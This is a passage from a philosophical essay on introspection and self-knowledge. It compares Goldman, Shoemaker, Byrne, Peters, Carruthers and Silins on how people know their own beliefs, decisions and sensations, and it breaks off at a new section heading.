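In his own theory from 2006, Goldman tries to explain how a person's brain could detect the type of a mental state she is in. On his account, introspection begins when she attends to one of her current mental states. The system then classifies the state by properties of its neural realisation. If one class of cells is highly active, it classifies the state as "pain", and if a different class is highly active, it classifies the state as "tickle". It classifies beliefs and desires in the same way. Goldman supposes that the classifications belong to an innate code, which has labels for broad types of state and for magnitudes such as degrees of confidence.

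The code doesn't have a label for each thing a person could believe, so Goldman too relies on copying. If Jim is fairly sure that it is raining, the system labels his state as a belief, adds a label for moderate confidence, and reuses the content "it is raining" in the resulting judgement. But Jim's visual experience is probably in a different format from his beliefs, so the system has to translate some of its detail before he can have a belief about that experience.

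Goldman's system is essentially the monitor that detects Jim's desire for tea, with a neural pattern as the signal. It relies on the pattern usually accompanying one type of attitude. If Jim imagined a storm so vividly that he activated the cells normally active when he believes something, he would wrongly judge that he believed there was a storm. He could also overlook a belief because he was attending to something else. Like the tea monitor, the system infers Jim's state without interpreting him, since it doesn't check whether he has looked out of the window.

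Peters objects that Goldman hasn't explained how the pattern comes to be linked to the judgement "I believe". While Jim is thinking about the rain, he is aware only of the rain, and it may be raining without his believing it. So it is hard to see how he could learn that this pattern of activity goes with believing and not with supposing. The objection is strong if the link has to be learned. If the code is innate, natural selection could have established the link, much as it presumably established which nerve signals hurt. Goldman then has to explain why selection would have favoured it. His account also requires that the patterns exist, which is plausible for pains and tickles. It is a much bolder conjecture that all beliefs share a neural signature, because they differ so much in subject and source.

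### Shoemaker's argument from self-blindness

The theories so far all treat a belief and the awareness of it as distinct states connected by a mechanism. Shoemaker thinks this is wrong in principle. If they were, the mechanism could be missing. A creature could then have normal intelligence, full rationality and the concept of belief, yet be able to learn about its own beliefs only as other people do, by observing what it says and does. Shoemaker calls such a creature self-blind, and he argues that self-blindness is impossible.

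Suppose that George is self-blind and believes that it is raining. If someone asks him about the weather, he says that it is raining. Now someone asks whether he *believes* that it is raining. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. George understands what belief is and is as rational as anyone, so he can see the absurdity and will not say no. He can also see that other people want to know his beliefs so that they can predict his actions and cooperate with him, which gives him a good reason to say yes.

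George will do the same for anything else he is prepared to assert, and he will talk about his beliefs just as other people talk about theirs. Shoemaker concludes that we would have no grounds for denying that George knows what he believes, and so George isn't self-blind. If that is right, then in a rational creature with the concept of belief, believing something and knowing that one believes it are more closely connected than any perceptual model allows. Shoemaker suggests that the two states overlap. For example, the brain activity that constitutes being in pain might be part of what constitutes believing that one is in pain.

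Amy Kind has replied that the argument confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness. A blind man who asks a passer-by can know that the traffic light is green without seeing it. Similarly, George may know by reasoning that he believes it is raining, even if he has no inner sense. Shoemaker could answer that George still isn't self-blind, since he hasn't reasoned from his own behaviour. But a defender of inner sense can accept this. The inner-sense theory implies that George could lack the scanner, but it allows that something else could do the scanner's job.

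One can also doubt whether George believes what he says about himself. He says "I believe that it is raining" because he has worked out that saying so is sensible. Shoemaker has to assume that a creature knows its own beliefs if it would act in every situation as though it did. Philosophers who identify mental states by their typical effects on behaviour will find this assumption natural, but someone who thinks that what goes on inside George also matters can reject it.

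Shoemaker's argument is aimed at any theory that separates a mental state from the awareness of it, however closely the theory follows the model of perception. Nichols's monitor doesn't use inner appearances, but it connects a belief to a distinct belief about it, and it could break. If Shoemaker is right, his argument counts against the monitor as much as against Armstrong's scanner. The argument doesn't rule out computation as such, though. Tyler Burge has pointed out that when I judge that I am thinking of a banana, I thereby think of a banana. A process that inserted a thought into the schema "I am thinking that ___" would compute a self-ascription containing that thought, so the self-ascription could not occur without it.

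George's procedure is to consider whether it is raining and, if so, to say that he believes it is. He never looks inward. Some philosophers think the rest of us know our beliefs in this way.

### From the world to the mind

Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that to answer whether I think there will be a third world war, I have to attend to the same things as I would to answer whether there will be one. I think about armies and alliances rather than examining myself. Philosophers call this transparency, because we seem to look through the belief to what it is about. Evans's observation alone doesn't explain how we get from an answer about war to a judgement about ourselves, and people have combined it with many different theories of that step.

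Byrne thinks the step is an inference. He compares it with following a rule such as "If the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door." The corresponding rule for self-knowledge is

If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

To find out whether he believes that it is raining, Jim considers whether it is raining. If he concludes that it is, he follows the rule and moves from that claim about the weather to the conclusion that he believes it is raining.

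Byrne reports in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that Matthew Boyle has called this inference "mad" because the premise is poor evidence for the conclusion. Although a ringing doorbell makes it likely that someone is at the door, rain doesn't make it likely that Jim believes it is raining, since it rains in many places without his having any opinion about it.

Byrne accepts that the premise isn't good evidence for the conclusion but holds that the inference still gives knowledge. Jim can only reason from "it is raining" if he believes that it is raining, and in that case the conclusion is true. The premise itself can be false. Byrne says that someone who wrongly thinks Carruthers was born in Uganda can come to know, by this inference, that she believes he was. But if she inferred that she had a visitor from a mistaken belief that the doorbell had rung, she would not thereby know that she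 had one. Peters reports that Byrne uses a test many philosophers associate with knowledge, which is whether the belief could easily have been false. A belief formed by following this rule could not easily have been false, because drawing the inference ensures that the conclusion is true.

Byrne's rule is odd in a deeper way than Boyle suggests. A good inference normally still works when we only suppose its premise. If we suppose that the kettle is whistling, we can conclude under that supposition that the water is boiling. But if Jim supposes that the number of stars is even, he can't conclude under that supposition that he believes it is even. If he could, he could also conclude, on supposing that the number is odd, that he believes it is odd. He would then have to believe one or the other, when in fact he believes neither. The rule is therefore safe only for someone who really believes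 the premise, and a person who wants her reasons to support her conclusions may feel that the rule is reliable but doesn't give her an argument.

Even so, the rule fits the broad definition of introspection very well. It is inferential, because it goes from one claim to another, it works only in the first person, and it doesn't use collateral information. The weather is in some sense part of Jim's circumstances, but he doesn't treat it as evidence about his state of mind, as he would if he reasoned that he must have noticed the rain because he is standing in it. He could use the rule just as well for a belief about the Battle of Hastings. The rule doesn't satisfy stricter definitions, which require introspection to be direct and to detect an existing state.

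It also has an advantage over the monitors, because it doesn't have to identify what type of attitude a representation belongs to. Reasoning already works from what a person believes, so only beliefs will trigger the rule. However, other attitudes need other rules. Byrne has proposed some, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of concluding that I want to go home from the judgement that it would be good to go home. This inference is riskier because the judgement doesn't guarantee the desire. People often judge that it would be good to see the dentist without wanting to go.

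Even for belief, the rule has limits. If nobody has ever asked Jim whether there will be a third world war, he may make up his mind while answering. What he then says about himself is true, but he hasn't discovered anything about what he believed a minute earlier. Roche and Peters both doubt that a person always believes what she judges. An employer may judge, after reading a good report, that older applicants are just as capable as younger ones, and go on rejecting them. If she applies the rule, she will conclude that she believes they are equally capable, and arguably she doesn't. So the rule may not guarantee a true conclusion. Peters thinks that judgement and belief go together reliably enough for the rule to provide knowledge in ordinary cases. That seems right, but it brings the rule closer to Goldman's code than the rule's defenders might like, since both would then rest on a generalisation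 with exceptions.

### Carruthers's dilemma

Carruthers accepts a world-to-mind account of how we know our perceptions, but he thinks it fails for beliefs. On this account, I find out whether I believe that whales are mammals by asking myself whether whales are mammals. Carruthers sees two possible forms the answer could take.

The answer may be an event in imagination, such as silently saying "Whales are mammals". Carruthers argues that the account then turns into expressivism, the view that when we talk about our own minds we express our mental states and don't report anything we have found out about them. The answer may instead be a judgement with no words or images. The system that applies Byrne's rule would then need to receive the information that a judgement with this content is occurring, and Carruthers says that this amounts to positing an inner sense.

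Byrne replies that people can reason from a premise without knowing that they believe it. Someone who hears the kettle whistling can infer that the water is boiling without first detecting her belief that the kettle is whistling. Likewise, she can infer that she believes that whales are mammals from the fact that they are, without first detecting that belief. Peters adds that if inference required knowledge of one's own attitudes, infants who don't yet have the concept of belief would be unable to make simple inferences, which is highly implausible.

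Byrne's reply works against the dilemma as Carruthers states it. The worry behind the dilemma is still sensible, because something must prevent people from applying the rule to what they merely suppose. But this doesn't require a detector either. Someone who only supposes that the kettle is whistling doesn't get up to make tea, and she doesn't need to classify her attitude to stay in her chair. Beliefs and suppositions have different effects, and one effect of a belief could be to trigger the rule.

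Byrne's rule is then hard to distinguish from the monitoring mechanism, because both start from "it is raining" and end with "I believe that it is raining". They differ in what carries out the transition. Nichols and Stich attribute it to a special device that could fail while the person went on reasoning normally, whereas Byrne attributes it to the person's general capacity for reasoning. Patients who had lost only the ability to reason, or only the ability to know their own beliefs, could therefore help to decide between the two accounts.

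### A rule that children might acquire

Byrne's account leaves unclear why anyone would start to follow a rule that looks mad. Peters tries to explain this by how children learn about other people. They discover, for instance, that they can find out whether someone believes something by asking her whether it is true. They can then ask themselves the same question.

Children also learn that people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. In a standard test, a child watches Sally put a marble in one box and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to another box. Three-year-olds consistently say that Sally will look for it in the second box, where it is. From about the age of four, children say that she will look in the first box, where she wrongly thinks it is.

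Suppose a child who understands this goes to fetch the marble herself, and somebody asks why she is going to the second box. She says, "Because the marble is in there." According to Peters, this answer conflicts with what she knows about people, because she knows that they act on their beliefs and not directly on the facts, yet she seems to be acting on a fact. She can't easily make an exception of herself, because when she acts on a false belief, other people tell her so and she fails to find what she was looking for. She resolves the conflict by reinterpreting "the marble is in there" as how things are from her own point of view, that is, as what she believes. After that she can move straight from any claim she accepts to the claim that she believes it. She doesn't have to think herself omniscient, because she still distinguishes how things are for her from how they are regardless of what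 anyone thinks.

The story is ingenious, but Peters has no direct evidence that children go through the process it describes. It also isn't clear that they would notice a conflict. We explain other people's actions by citing facts too (Pam is taking an umbrella because it is raining), and this is puzzling only if Pam is mistaken about the weather. A child who talked about others this way would have no special reason to worry about explaining her own actions the same way.

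Peters argues that once the child has the rule, she no longer needs the reasoning that led her to it. People tend to replace laborious procedures with easier ones, so she will go directly from "the marble is in there" to "I believe that the marble is in there" by a purely causal mechanism, which Peters compares to the one Nichols and Stich describe. For this reason he denies that the resulting self-knowledge is inferential. He takes two definitions from Quassim Cassam. Knowledge of a belief is psychologically non-inferential if the person didn't infer it from evidence about mental states, and epistemically non-inferential if its justification doesn't come from the person's justification for believing something else. The child's knowledge meets the first definition because her only premise is about a marble. It meets the second because, even if she had no good reason to think the marble was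 in the box, she would be justified in thinking that she believed it was, since judgements are a reliable guide to beliefs.

On these definitions, the same may be true of Byrne's account, since his premise isn't about a mental state either and doesn't need to be justified or even true. So the disagreement over whether this kind of self-knowledge is inferential is partly verbal. Peters's mechanism is also inferential by the definition that counts vision as inferential. Like the rule about Jim's hunger signal, it isn't interpretive, even though it originates in mindreading.

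Carruthers can agree that people answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world, but explain the next step differently. The person says to herself "The marble is in there", and her mindreading system interprets the sentence as a sign of what she believes. Peters objects that the direct route is simpler and so more likely to be the one people use. But that route is available only if a belief can reach the system that ascribes beliefs without first turning into a sentence or an image. Carruthers argues that only sensory material can enter conscious thinking, and Peters concedes that his own account would face a serious problem if that were true.

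## The theory that we interpret ourselves as we interpret others

Carruthers's claim about sensory material is part of his interpretive sensory-access theory, which describes which parts of the mind can pass information to which others. His essay for the National Humanities Center summarizes the theory in three claims: a single mindreading faculty produces all our knowledge of propositional attitudes, both our own and other people's; this faculty can use only sensory information; and it must always interpret that information, whoever the attitudes belong to.

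The second claim relies on global broadcasting, an idea Carruthers takes from the psychologist Bernard Baars. When someone attends to a sight or a sound, the brain makes the resulting representation available to many systems at once, including those that store memories, produce emotions, form beliefs and plan what to do. If Jim hears quick footsteps in the corridor, the sound may remind him of Pam, make him uneasy about a late report and prompt him to close the game on his screen. The sound also reaches his mindreading system, which judges that Pam is in a hurry. Mental images and inner speech are broadcast in the same way, because the brain produces them largely with the mechanisms it uses for perception.

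The systems that receive the broadcast produce judgements and decisions, but on Carruthers's theory these are not broadcast themselves, and nothing carries them directly to the mindreading system. If Jim decides to leave early, that system can infer his decision only from its effects, such as an image of the car park or the silent words "I'd better go". Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism would supply the direct connection that Carruthers says is missing, so the two theories differ about the mind's architecture.

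Carruthers has an evolutionary reason for thinking that mindreading has no direct connection to one's own attitudes. Mindreading is useful for dealing with other people, and for that it needs information from the eyes and ears. A direct connection to one's own attitudes would have to bring some further benefit. *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge* (Rimkevičius 2020) reports that Carruthers takes most theorists to think this benefit would be better control over one's own attitudes. Carruthers replies that people control their thinking only indirectly, for example by repeating something they want to memorise. His argument gives some reason to doubt that there is a direct connection, but not a strong one, because the connection might have had another use. For example, an animal that lives by cooperating could gain a good deal from telling its partners quickly and accurately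 what it wants.

### Deciding without moving

In *How we know our minds* (1993), Gopnik pointed out that many three-year-olds are consistently wrong about psychological states they were in moments earlier, and have similar trouble reporting other people's. She concluded that adults are mistaken in thinking they know their own states by experience and other people's by inference. She drew this conclusion about psychological states in general, whereas Carruthers makes an exception for perceptions, images and feelings.

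The exception matters for Nichols and Stich's objection that people can report their thoughts while sitting still. They distinguish three versions of the theory theory by the evidence each allows. In the first, people have only their background beliefs and what they can perceive of themselves and their surroundings. Nichols and Stich call this the "crazy" version and doubt that anyone holds it. The second adds information that only the person has, but its defenders hardly describe this information beyond Gopnik's "Cartesian buzz". In the third, the additional information comes from the mental states themselves.

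Carruthers's theory is a more detailed version of the second kind. Goldman's example of someone who sits still and becomes aware of deciding to fetch a book shows how much detail there is to add. An observer sees a woman in a chair, but the woman herself may have a mental image of the book on its shelf or of her hand reaching for it. She may hear herself say silently, "I'd better look that up". She may feel her legs tense, or feel a little annoyed at having to get up. She can also remember that she was just trying to recall a quotation, and see that the book on her lap is the wrong one.

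No item on this list is a decision, and each fits several explanations. She might picture the book because she is admiring its cover, or remembering who gave it to her. Taken together, though, the picture, the words and the missing quotation have few explanations other than that she has decided to fetch the book. Her mindreading system could reach that conclusion too quickly for her to notice any reasoning, as it does when she sees a friend pat his pockets at the front door and realises that he is looking for his keys.

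So the objection about sitting still defeats a theory on which people have only their behaviour and background knowledge to go on, but it doesn't defeat Carruthers's. It shows that the woman needs evidence other than her behaviour. It doesn't show that she needs access to the decision itself. This answer does commit Carruthers to a prediction that Rimkevičius lists first among the theory's six, namely that people never attribute an attitude to themselves without some sensory cue. If the woman insists that there were no words or images and that she simply knew, Carruthers has to say that she overlooked the cue or forgot it. He may be right, but if he could say this about every such report, none of them would count against him, and he needs evidence that people do overlook such things. (Later sections take up the evidence for the theory, from experiments, patients and sampled reports of thought.)

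### Why perceptions are an exception

In a second article from 2009, *Introspection: Divided and Partly Eliminated*, Carruthers accepts that people have introspective access to their perceptions, images, emotional feelings and bodily sensations, but denies that they have such access to their judgements and decisions. According to Byrne's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he also accepts introspective access to "current feelings of wanting or liking". On this view, Jim can introspect a craving for tea as he feels it, but not his decision to make some or his intention to give up tea in the new year.

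These self-attributions can count as introspection even though Carruthers thinks that the mindreading system produces them too. To judge that Jim sees the kettle, the system needs only the visual representation it already has, so it isn't interpreting him. Jim also uses a different method for other people, since he has to consider where Pam is standing and which way she is facing to judge that she sees the kettle.

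Byrne doubts this argument because his distinction between two kinds of access to a belief also applies to perception. It is uncontroversial that the mindreading system receives information about Jim's surroundings, such as that there is a red tomato there, but not that it receives the information that he sees one. The systems that plan his lunch receive the same information about his surroundings, and nobody concludes that he knows what he is seeing through them. Byrne says that Carruthers doesn't confuse the two kinds of access, but gives no other reason to think that the mindreading system supplies our knowledge of our perceptions.

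Carruthers has a partial answer. The judgement "I see a red tomato" requires the concept of seeing, which the mindreading system has and the system that plans lunch presumably doesn't. Mindreading is therefore the natural candidate for making the judgement, but it still has to work out from the presence of a tomato that Jim sees it. As Byrne points out, Jim might know that a red tomato is there because he can feel a ripe one in his hand in the dark, and then he would be wrong to conclude that he sees it. Carruthers suggests that the system can recognise that Jim is seeing by properties of the content itself. This is plausible, since vision, unlike touch, presents a tomato as having a certain colour and as partly hidden by the bowl.

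Byrne's distinction also affects the rest of the theory, because the mindreading system has to use images and inner speech as evidence. If the system received only the information that a certain book is on the second shelf, it would have a fact about the book but little evidence of what anyone had decided. To treat the woman's image as a clue to her decision, the system has to register that she is *imagining* the book. Carruthers therefore needs his account of how people recognise their own sensory states to work for imagery as well as for vision, or the system will have nothing to interpret.

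Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek think the exception for perceptions should extend to beliefs. If you know that Louise is an expert on British history, you might conclude that she knows the Battle of Hastings was in 1066. You could not reach this conclusion without your own belief about the date. So the mindreading system seems to have access to your beliefs when it interprets Louise, and Friedman and Petrashek infer that it could just as easily attribute those beliefs to you.

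Byrne answers them with the same distinction. To interpret Louise, the mindreading system needs what you believe, that the battle took place in 1066, but not the further information that you believe it. This is right, but Carruthers can't rely on it alone, since he thinks that a visual representation is enough for "I see a person smiling". He needs some difference between seeing and believing. One difference is that a visual representation is recognisably different from a tactile one, whereas "the battle took place in 1066" has the same content whether a person believes it or only supposes it. Someone who accepts Byrne's world-to-mind inference will reply that the system doesn't need a recognisable mark, because it can move directly from the date to "I believe that the battle took place in 1066". To rule out that reply, Carruthers has to hold that the date reaches the mindreading system only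 in some sensory form, such as the silent words "ten sixty-six", and never as a bare belief.

### Inner speech as evidence

Silent sentences are the most informative evidence on the woman's list, but Carruthers holds that she has to interpret even these, although she produced them herself. Suppose she silently says, "I have to get to the bank." The sound of the word "bank" doesn't determine whether she means a lender or the side of a river. If a friend said the same sentence aloud, she would use what she knew about his plans to understand it, and on Carruthers's view she interprets her own sentence in the same way. If she has just been worrying about an unpaid bill, the financial meaning will come to her at once, and she won't notice the other one.

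Once she knows what the sentence means, she still has to work out which attitude it expresses. The same words could express a decision, a reminder of something she decided yesterday, or an excuse she is rehearsing for leaving a party. To interpret them as a decision, she has to rely on what else she has been thinking and doing. This second step matters more to Carruthers's argument than the first, because even an unambiguous sentence would require it.

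One could object that the woman knows which bank she meant because an intention to talk about that bank produced the sentence. Carruthers can agree that the intention produced it, but on his theory the mindreading system receives the words without the intention. The bank example illustrates his view but doesn't establish it, since anyone who believes in direct access to intentions will say that she never faces the ambiguity.

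A philosopher who commented on Carruthers's essay for the National Humanities Center raised a different difficulty. Suppose I silently say "University fees should not be raised" and conclude that I believe it. I seem to need some reason to think that I usually believe what I silently say. To get one, I would have had to compare my past silent sentences with my beliefs at the time, which seems to require another way of knowing my beliefs. But I could have learned from other people that sincere speakers generally act as though what they say is true, and applied this to myself. Or the assumption could be built into the comprehension system, as the assumption about light may be built into vision, and be reliable even though nobody has checked it. The second answer will satisfy only those who think a reliable process can give people knowledge without their having a reason to trust it.

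People also say things that look like reports of direct self-knowledge. When someone asks Jim for the date of the Battle of Hastings, he may answer, "1066, I believe." Carruthers argues that Jim can say this without first discovering anything about his own mind. His belief about the date can cause him to say "1066", and "I believe" can work like "probably", making the answer more tentative. Jim might come to believe that he has this belief only afterwards, when his mindreading system interprets what he has said. If the conversation moves on, that might never happen.

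Attitudes can lead to speech without passing through the mindreading system, which helps to explain how self-interpretation could be accurate as often as it is. What Jim says is usually a good guide to what he believes, even if it is his only guide. Carruthers thinks the world-to-mind theory collapses into expressivism. His own account resembles that expressivism but adds a second stage, in which the person interprets the expression and learns something from it. Carruthers still has to explain why Jim adds "I believe" when he gives the date 1066 but not when he gives his own date of birth. Perhaps a weak memory makes Jim's speech hesitant, as a sore foot makes someone limp, without anything in Jim having judged that the memory is weak.

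A sentence in inner speech might sometimes be a decision as well as express one. The woman who silently says "I'll get that book" may seem to make up her mind by saying it. Carruthers replies that a decision settles what a person will do, and that the sentence doesn't settle anything by itself. It leads her to act only if she takes it to express a decision and wants to carry that decision out. He therefore holds that she can introspect the sentence but that the sentence isn't an attitude. In his essay he concludes that there are hardly any conscious propositional attitudes and no conscious agency.

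That conclusion seems hasty. Saying "I promise" is promising, even though it commits the speaker only because her listeners understand her and expect her to do what she says. Likewise, silently saying "I'll get that book" could be deciding, even though it leads to action only with the help of other mental states. If Carruthers is right about how the sentence leads to action, the woman may also seem to know her decisions better than she does. Suppose she had decided nothing and mistook an idle sentence for a decision. She might then get up because she believed she had decided to, and nobody, including her, would have reason to suspect a mistake.

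Carruthers concedes that much of this evidence is private. Only the woman can see her mental image of the shelf or hear her silent sentence, so she has peculiar access to her decisions. He still denies that she introspects them, because she uses the same method she would use on public evidence. A historian with sole access to a family's archive may learn things about the family that her colleagues can't, but she reads the letters as any historian would. The woman likewise interprets her images and sentences as she would a friend's gestures and remarks, by asking (without noticing it) what state of mind would make sense of them in the circumstances.

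### Why self-knowledge seems direct

If people interpret themselves all day long, one would expect them to have noticed. Carruthers thinks that they haven't because of how the mindreading system deals with other people. Much of what we know about others comes from what they say about themselves. When Pam says that she is bored, Jim could ask himself how she found out and whether she has misread the signs. It is far simpler to assume that if Pam thinks she is bored, she is. Since people are usually right about such things, a mindreading system that takes this shortcut loses little accuracy and saves a great deal of work. Carruthers states the shortcut as two rules, which may be innate or learned:

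If someone thinks that she is in a mental state, then she is in it.

If someone thinks that she is not in a mental state, then she is not in it.

These rules leave a person no room for doubt when she applies them to herself. Suppose Jim wonders whether he wants to leave his job or only thinks he does. Once he accepts that he thinks so, he concludes by the first rule that he does want to leave. Carruthers says that people are baffled at first when asked how they could be wrong about their own thoughts, and that they see how only after reflecting on something like self-deception.

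The rules also help to explain why we sometimes notice ourselves interpreting other people but hardly ever notice ourselves interpreting our own speech. When Jim hears a colleague say "Nice work", his language and mindreading systems quickly settle on a first interpretation. If the evidence for it is weak, another interpretation is nearly as good, or a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, Carruthers expects the mindreading system to trigger slower, more deliberate thinking, and Jim wonders whether she was being sarcastic. This extra check is useful because people can deceive each other. When Jim silently says "Nice work" himself, the system treats its access to his mind as direct and accepts the first interpretation without a check. His interpretation of himself is as fallible as his interpretation of his colleague, but he is almost never aware of making it.

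Carruthers argues in *How we know our own minds* that the common belief in introspection should carry no weight. If the mindreading system would give people the impression that self-knowledge is direct whether or not it was, that impression isn't evidence either way. A simpler explanation is that self-knowledge seems direct because it is. Carruthers compares this with the universal belief that water is wet, which people hold because water is wet and they have plenty of evidence of it. He argues that the only evidence about self-knowledge is that people's reports of their attitudes generally fit their behaviour. This shows that the reports are reliable, but vision is reliable too, and philosophers have often been sceptical about it. He says they have never been sceptical about knowledge of one's own thoughts.

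Byrne thinks that Carruthers explains the wrong belief. Carruthers mainly explains, roughly, why people find it hard to see how they could be mistaken about their own minds. It doesn't follow that people believe they have non-interpretive access, an idea Byrne considers too technical for most people to have an opinion about. An ordinary person might not object to being told that she understands her inner speech with roughly the mechanisms she uses to understand her friends. If Byrne is right, Carruthers has less common sense to explain away than he supposes, which helps his theory but makes his explanation less important.

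Carruthers says that the rules rule out ignorance of one's own mind, but the second rule applies only to someone who has an opinion about their own state of mind. While Andy's name escaped Pam, she may have had no view on whether she believed that he was called Andy, so neither rule applied. The rules can account for the feeling that we can't be wrong about our thoughts, but they account less well for the old idea that we can't have a thought without knowing about it.

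The shortcut resembles the assumption that light comes from above, since both are general assumptions that can be false, but it has a different role in self-knowledge. The assumptions behind vision and Jim's first monitor help to produce a judgement, whereas Carruthers's first rule starts from a judgement that somebody has already made about her own mind. The rule helps Jim to work out Pam's state when she says that she is bored. When he applies it to himself, it lets him infer that he wants tea from the fact that he thinks he does, so it can't explain how he came to think so. The picture of direct access behind the rule could also be false even if Jim were never wrong about what he wanted, since he might have interpreted himself correctly every time.

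## Mixed cases and rival criteria for introspection

Carruthers's distinction is easiest to apply when a judgement about oneself has a single source, but many such judgements have several. A woman may work out what she wants from feelings that only she can notice. She may decide that she is in pain partly because of a sensation and partly because of what somebody has just told her. Philosophers disagree about whether she is introspecting in these cases, and some deny that introspecting rules out interpreting.

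### Inferring from private evidence

Nicholas Silins, in *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, defines introspective judgements as those that people form about their own minds in a way available only to them, or in Byrne's terms, a peculiar way. The definition excludes methods that people can also use on other minds, but it leaves open whether introspection involves inference and whether there are many ways of doing it.

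Suppose you wonder whether you are hoping for a birthday call. You imagine the day passing without one, realise that you would be disappointed, and conclude that you are hoping for a call. This takes an inference, because expecting to be disappointed isn't the same as hoping. Silins nevertheless considers it a paradigm case of introspection. He argues that nobody else could reach your premise the way you did, so nobody else could reach your conclusion that way either.

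Carruthers can accept every step of this story. He allows that people introspect their feelings, including any pang you feel while imagining the silent phone. But you use the pang as evidence of a different state, the hope, and he calls that interpretation.

Silins's usage is closer to the ordinary one, since most people would say you had looked inward to find out what you hoped for. But his argument applies very widely. Suppose Jim notices a dull ache behind his eyes, remembers reading in a magazine that such aches come from suppressed resentment, and concludes that he resents his boss. Nobody else could notice the ache as he did, so by that argument his conclusion is introspective too, although it depends far more on the magazine than on anything he found in himself. We could exclude this case by requiring that the final step also be one nobody else could take, but that would exclude the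 birthday call too, because a friend who knew you expected to be disappointed could infer your hope just as easily.

Whether your premise is peculiar to you is also debatable. A friend could imagine your birthday from your point of view, feel let down on your behalf, and conclude that you would be disappointed. Some philosophers, including Goldman, think we often understand other people this way. The best reply is that your own hopes affect what you feel when you imagine the day. If you secretly dreaded the call, you would probably feel relieved. Your friend has to guess which hopes to imagine having, and she can't tell from her own feelings whether she guessed wrong.

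This reply makes the birthday case look less like ordinary interpretation. If your hope helps to cause the pang, the pang is a little like the signal that Jim's desire for tea produces in his brain. You are then detecting the hope if such pangs are part of hoping, but using something else as evidence of it if they are only an effect. Carruthers's definition doesn't settle which they are, just as it doesn't settle the case of the woman who feels her chest tighten before she gets her medical results.

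Silins refers to Krista Lawlor and Quassim Cassam for further discussion of such cases. Both are associated with inferentialism, the view that people often know their own attitudes by inferring them from evidence, much of it inner. Suppose Pam can't tell whether she wants a job in another city. Over a week she notices that she keeps picturing the apartment she would rent there, that she was relieved when the employer extended the deadline, and that she feels flat when she imagines staying. No single observation settles the matter, since she might, for example, be relieved only because she hates filling in forms, but together they make it likely that she wants the job.

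Inferentialism is most convincing about wants like Pam's, which are important, unsettled and mixed with other feelings. It is less convincing about Jim's desire for tea, because he doesn't seem to gather any evidence for it. An inferentialist can say that Jim infers it too quickly to notice, but Pam's case doesn't support this, because she knows she is working something out. People sometimes make deliberate inferences about themselves, but Carruthers needs a further argument to show that a mindreading system makes such inferences every time.

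### When outside information affects a judgement

Silins discusses an example that Christopher Hill attributes to Rogers Albritton. During a fraternity initiation, a student sees a razor, is then blindfolded, and hears that someone is about to draw it across his throat. The others instead touch his throat with an icicle. He cries out, believing for a moment that he is in pain, and then realises that the sensation is one of cold.

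The student's first judgement depends on a sensation that only he has and on a threat that everyone in the room heard. Taken literally, Carruthers's definition makes the judgement interpretive, because the threat is information about the student's circumstances. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, think the definition is too broad, since introspection is also supposed to use information about a person's current mental life. They take Carruthers to mean only processes that have no direct access to mental states and no mechanism specifically for detecting them. On their reading, the student may still be introspecting, since he may have direct access to the sensation but misjudge it because of the threat.

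The word "other" in Carruthers's definition resolves part of their complaint, because it means a process can use information about the state it reports without counting as interpretive. But it doesn't help when a process uses other information as well. Jim's more accurate monitor, which combined a signal from his desire with information about his behaviour, is interpretive on the literal reading of the definition and introspective on the reading Fiala and Nichols suggest. Carruthers's thesis about attitudes is bold on either reading, because he denies that people have any such signal.

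Silins uses the icicle case to argue that introspection sometimes goes wrong. A defender of infallibility might reply that the student didn't introspect, because he relied on what he had been told. Silins then imagines a more reflective student who also judges, by introspection, that introspection led him to believe he was in pain. If it did, that belief is an introspective mistake, and if it didn't, his introspective judgement about how he formed the belief is mistaken.

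The argument works only if people can introspect how they reached a judgement, and many philosophers deny that we have introspective access to the causes of our mental states. Silins thinks their view is too restrictive. When someone works out an answer by conscious reasoning, she seems to know that she reasoned her way to it, and she doesn't seem to learn this from evidence that others could use. That is plausible, but the student wasn't consciously reasoning. In the moment before he cried out, he could hardly tell how far the threat was affecting his judgement.

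Eric Schwitzgebel defends a pluralist view in *Introspection, What?* (2012). He thinks that a single introspective judgement can involve many processes, including perception, and that different judgements involve different combinations. The ways he lists of coming to ascribe mental states to oneself include moving directly from *p* to "I believe that *p*" and applying folk psychology to one's own behaviour. According to Silins, Schwitzgebel suggests that what makes a judgement introspective is that the person means it to be sensitive to her own mental states and that at least some of the processes involved can apply only to those states.

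Schwitzgebel gives an example similar to Albritton's. If I see you move behind me with a red-hot poker and then feel a sudden touch on my neck, I may judge that I feel heat and pain even if you touched me with an ice cube. He also argues that judgements about experience shade into judgements about the world. Someone looking at a tablecloth may go from "that's blue" to "it looks blue to me" without noticing any change, and almost the same processes seem to produce both judgements. Schwitzgebel concludes that introspection may sometimes be little more than perception with a slightly different aim.

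Silins accepts that a judgement can be both introspective and perceptual, but he rejects these arguments for it. A purist can agree that seeing the poker affects what I judge about my sensation, yet deny that I made the judgement by introspection. Silins also rejects the claim that introspection and perception have no sharp border. He describes someone in sensory deprivation who correctly judges that she isn't perceiving anything outside her. She is introspecting with nothing to perceive, so the two processes must be separable. This is a good reason to think introspection can occur without outward perception, but it doesn't show how often perception contributes when there is something to perceive.

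Silins himself argues from his definition that mixed judgements can be introspective. A person who uses perception or testimony is still introspecting, on his view, if her judgement doesn't depend solely on sources available to others. He calls this partial peculiarity. The student's judgement meets this condition, so he can count it as introspective without the example of a second, more reflective student.

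Not every judgement that feels like introspection counts as introspection. Someone who has just finished lunch may infer from her empty plate that she feels full, while believing that she is going by her stomach. She may be right that she is full but wrong about how she knows, since anyone at the table could reach the same conclusion from the plate. Silins suggests that something like this happened to people who ate from soup bowls that secretly refilled. He therefore separates two kinds of reliability: how often people's introspective judgements are true, and how often people are right that they are introspecting.

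If her stomach contributes even slightly, though, her judgement counts as introspective under partial peculiarity. The criterion sets no minimum contribution, so a judgement based almost entirely on the plate counts as much as one based almost entirely on her stomach.

### Degrees of interpretation

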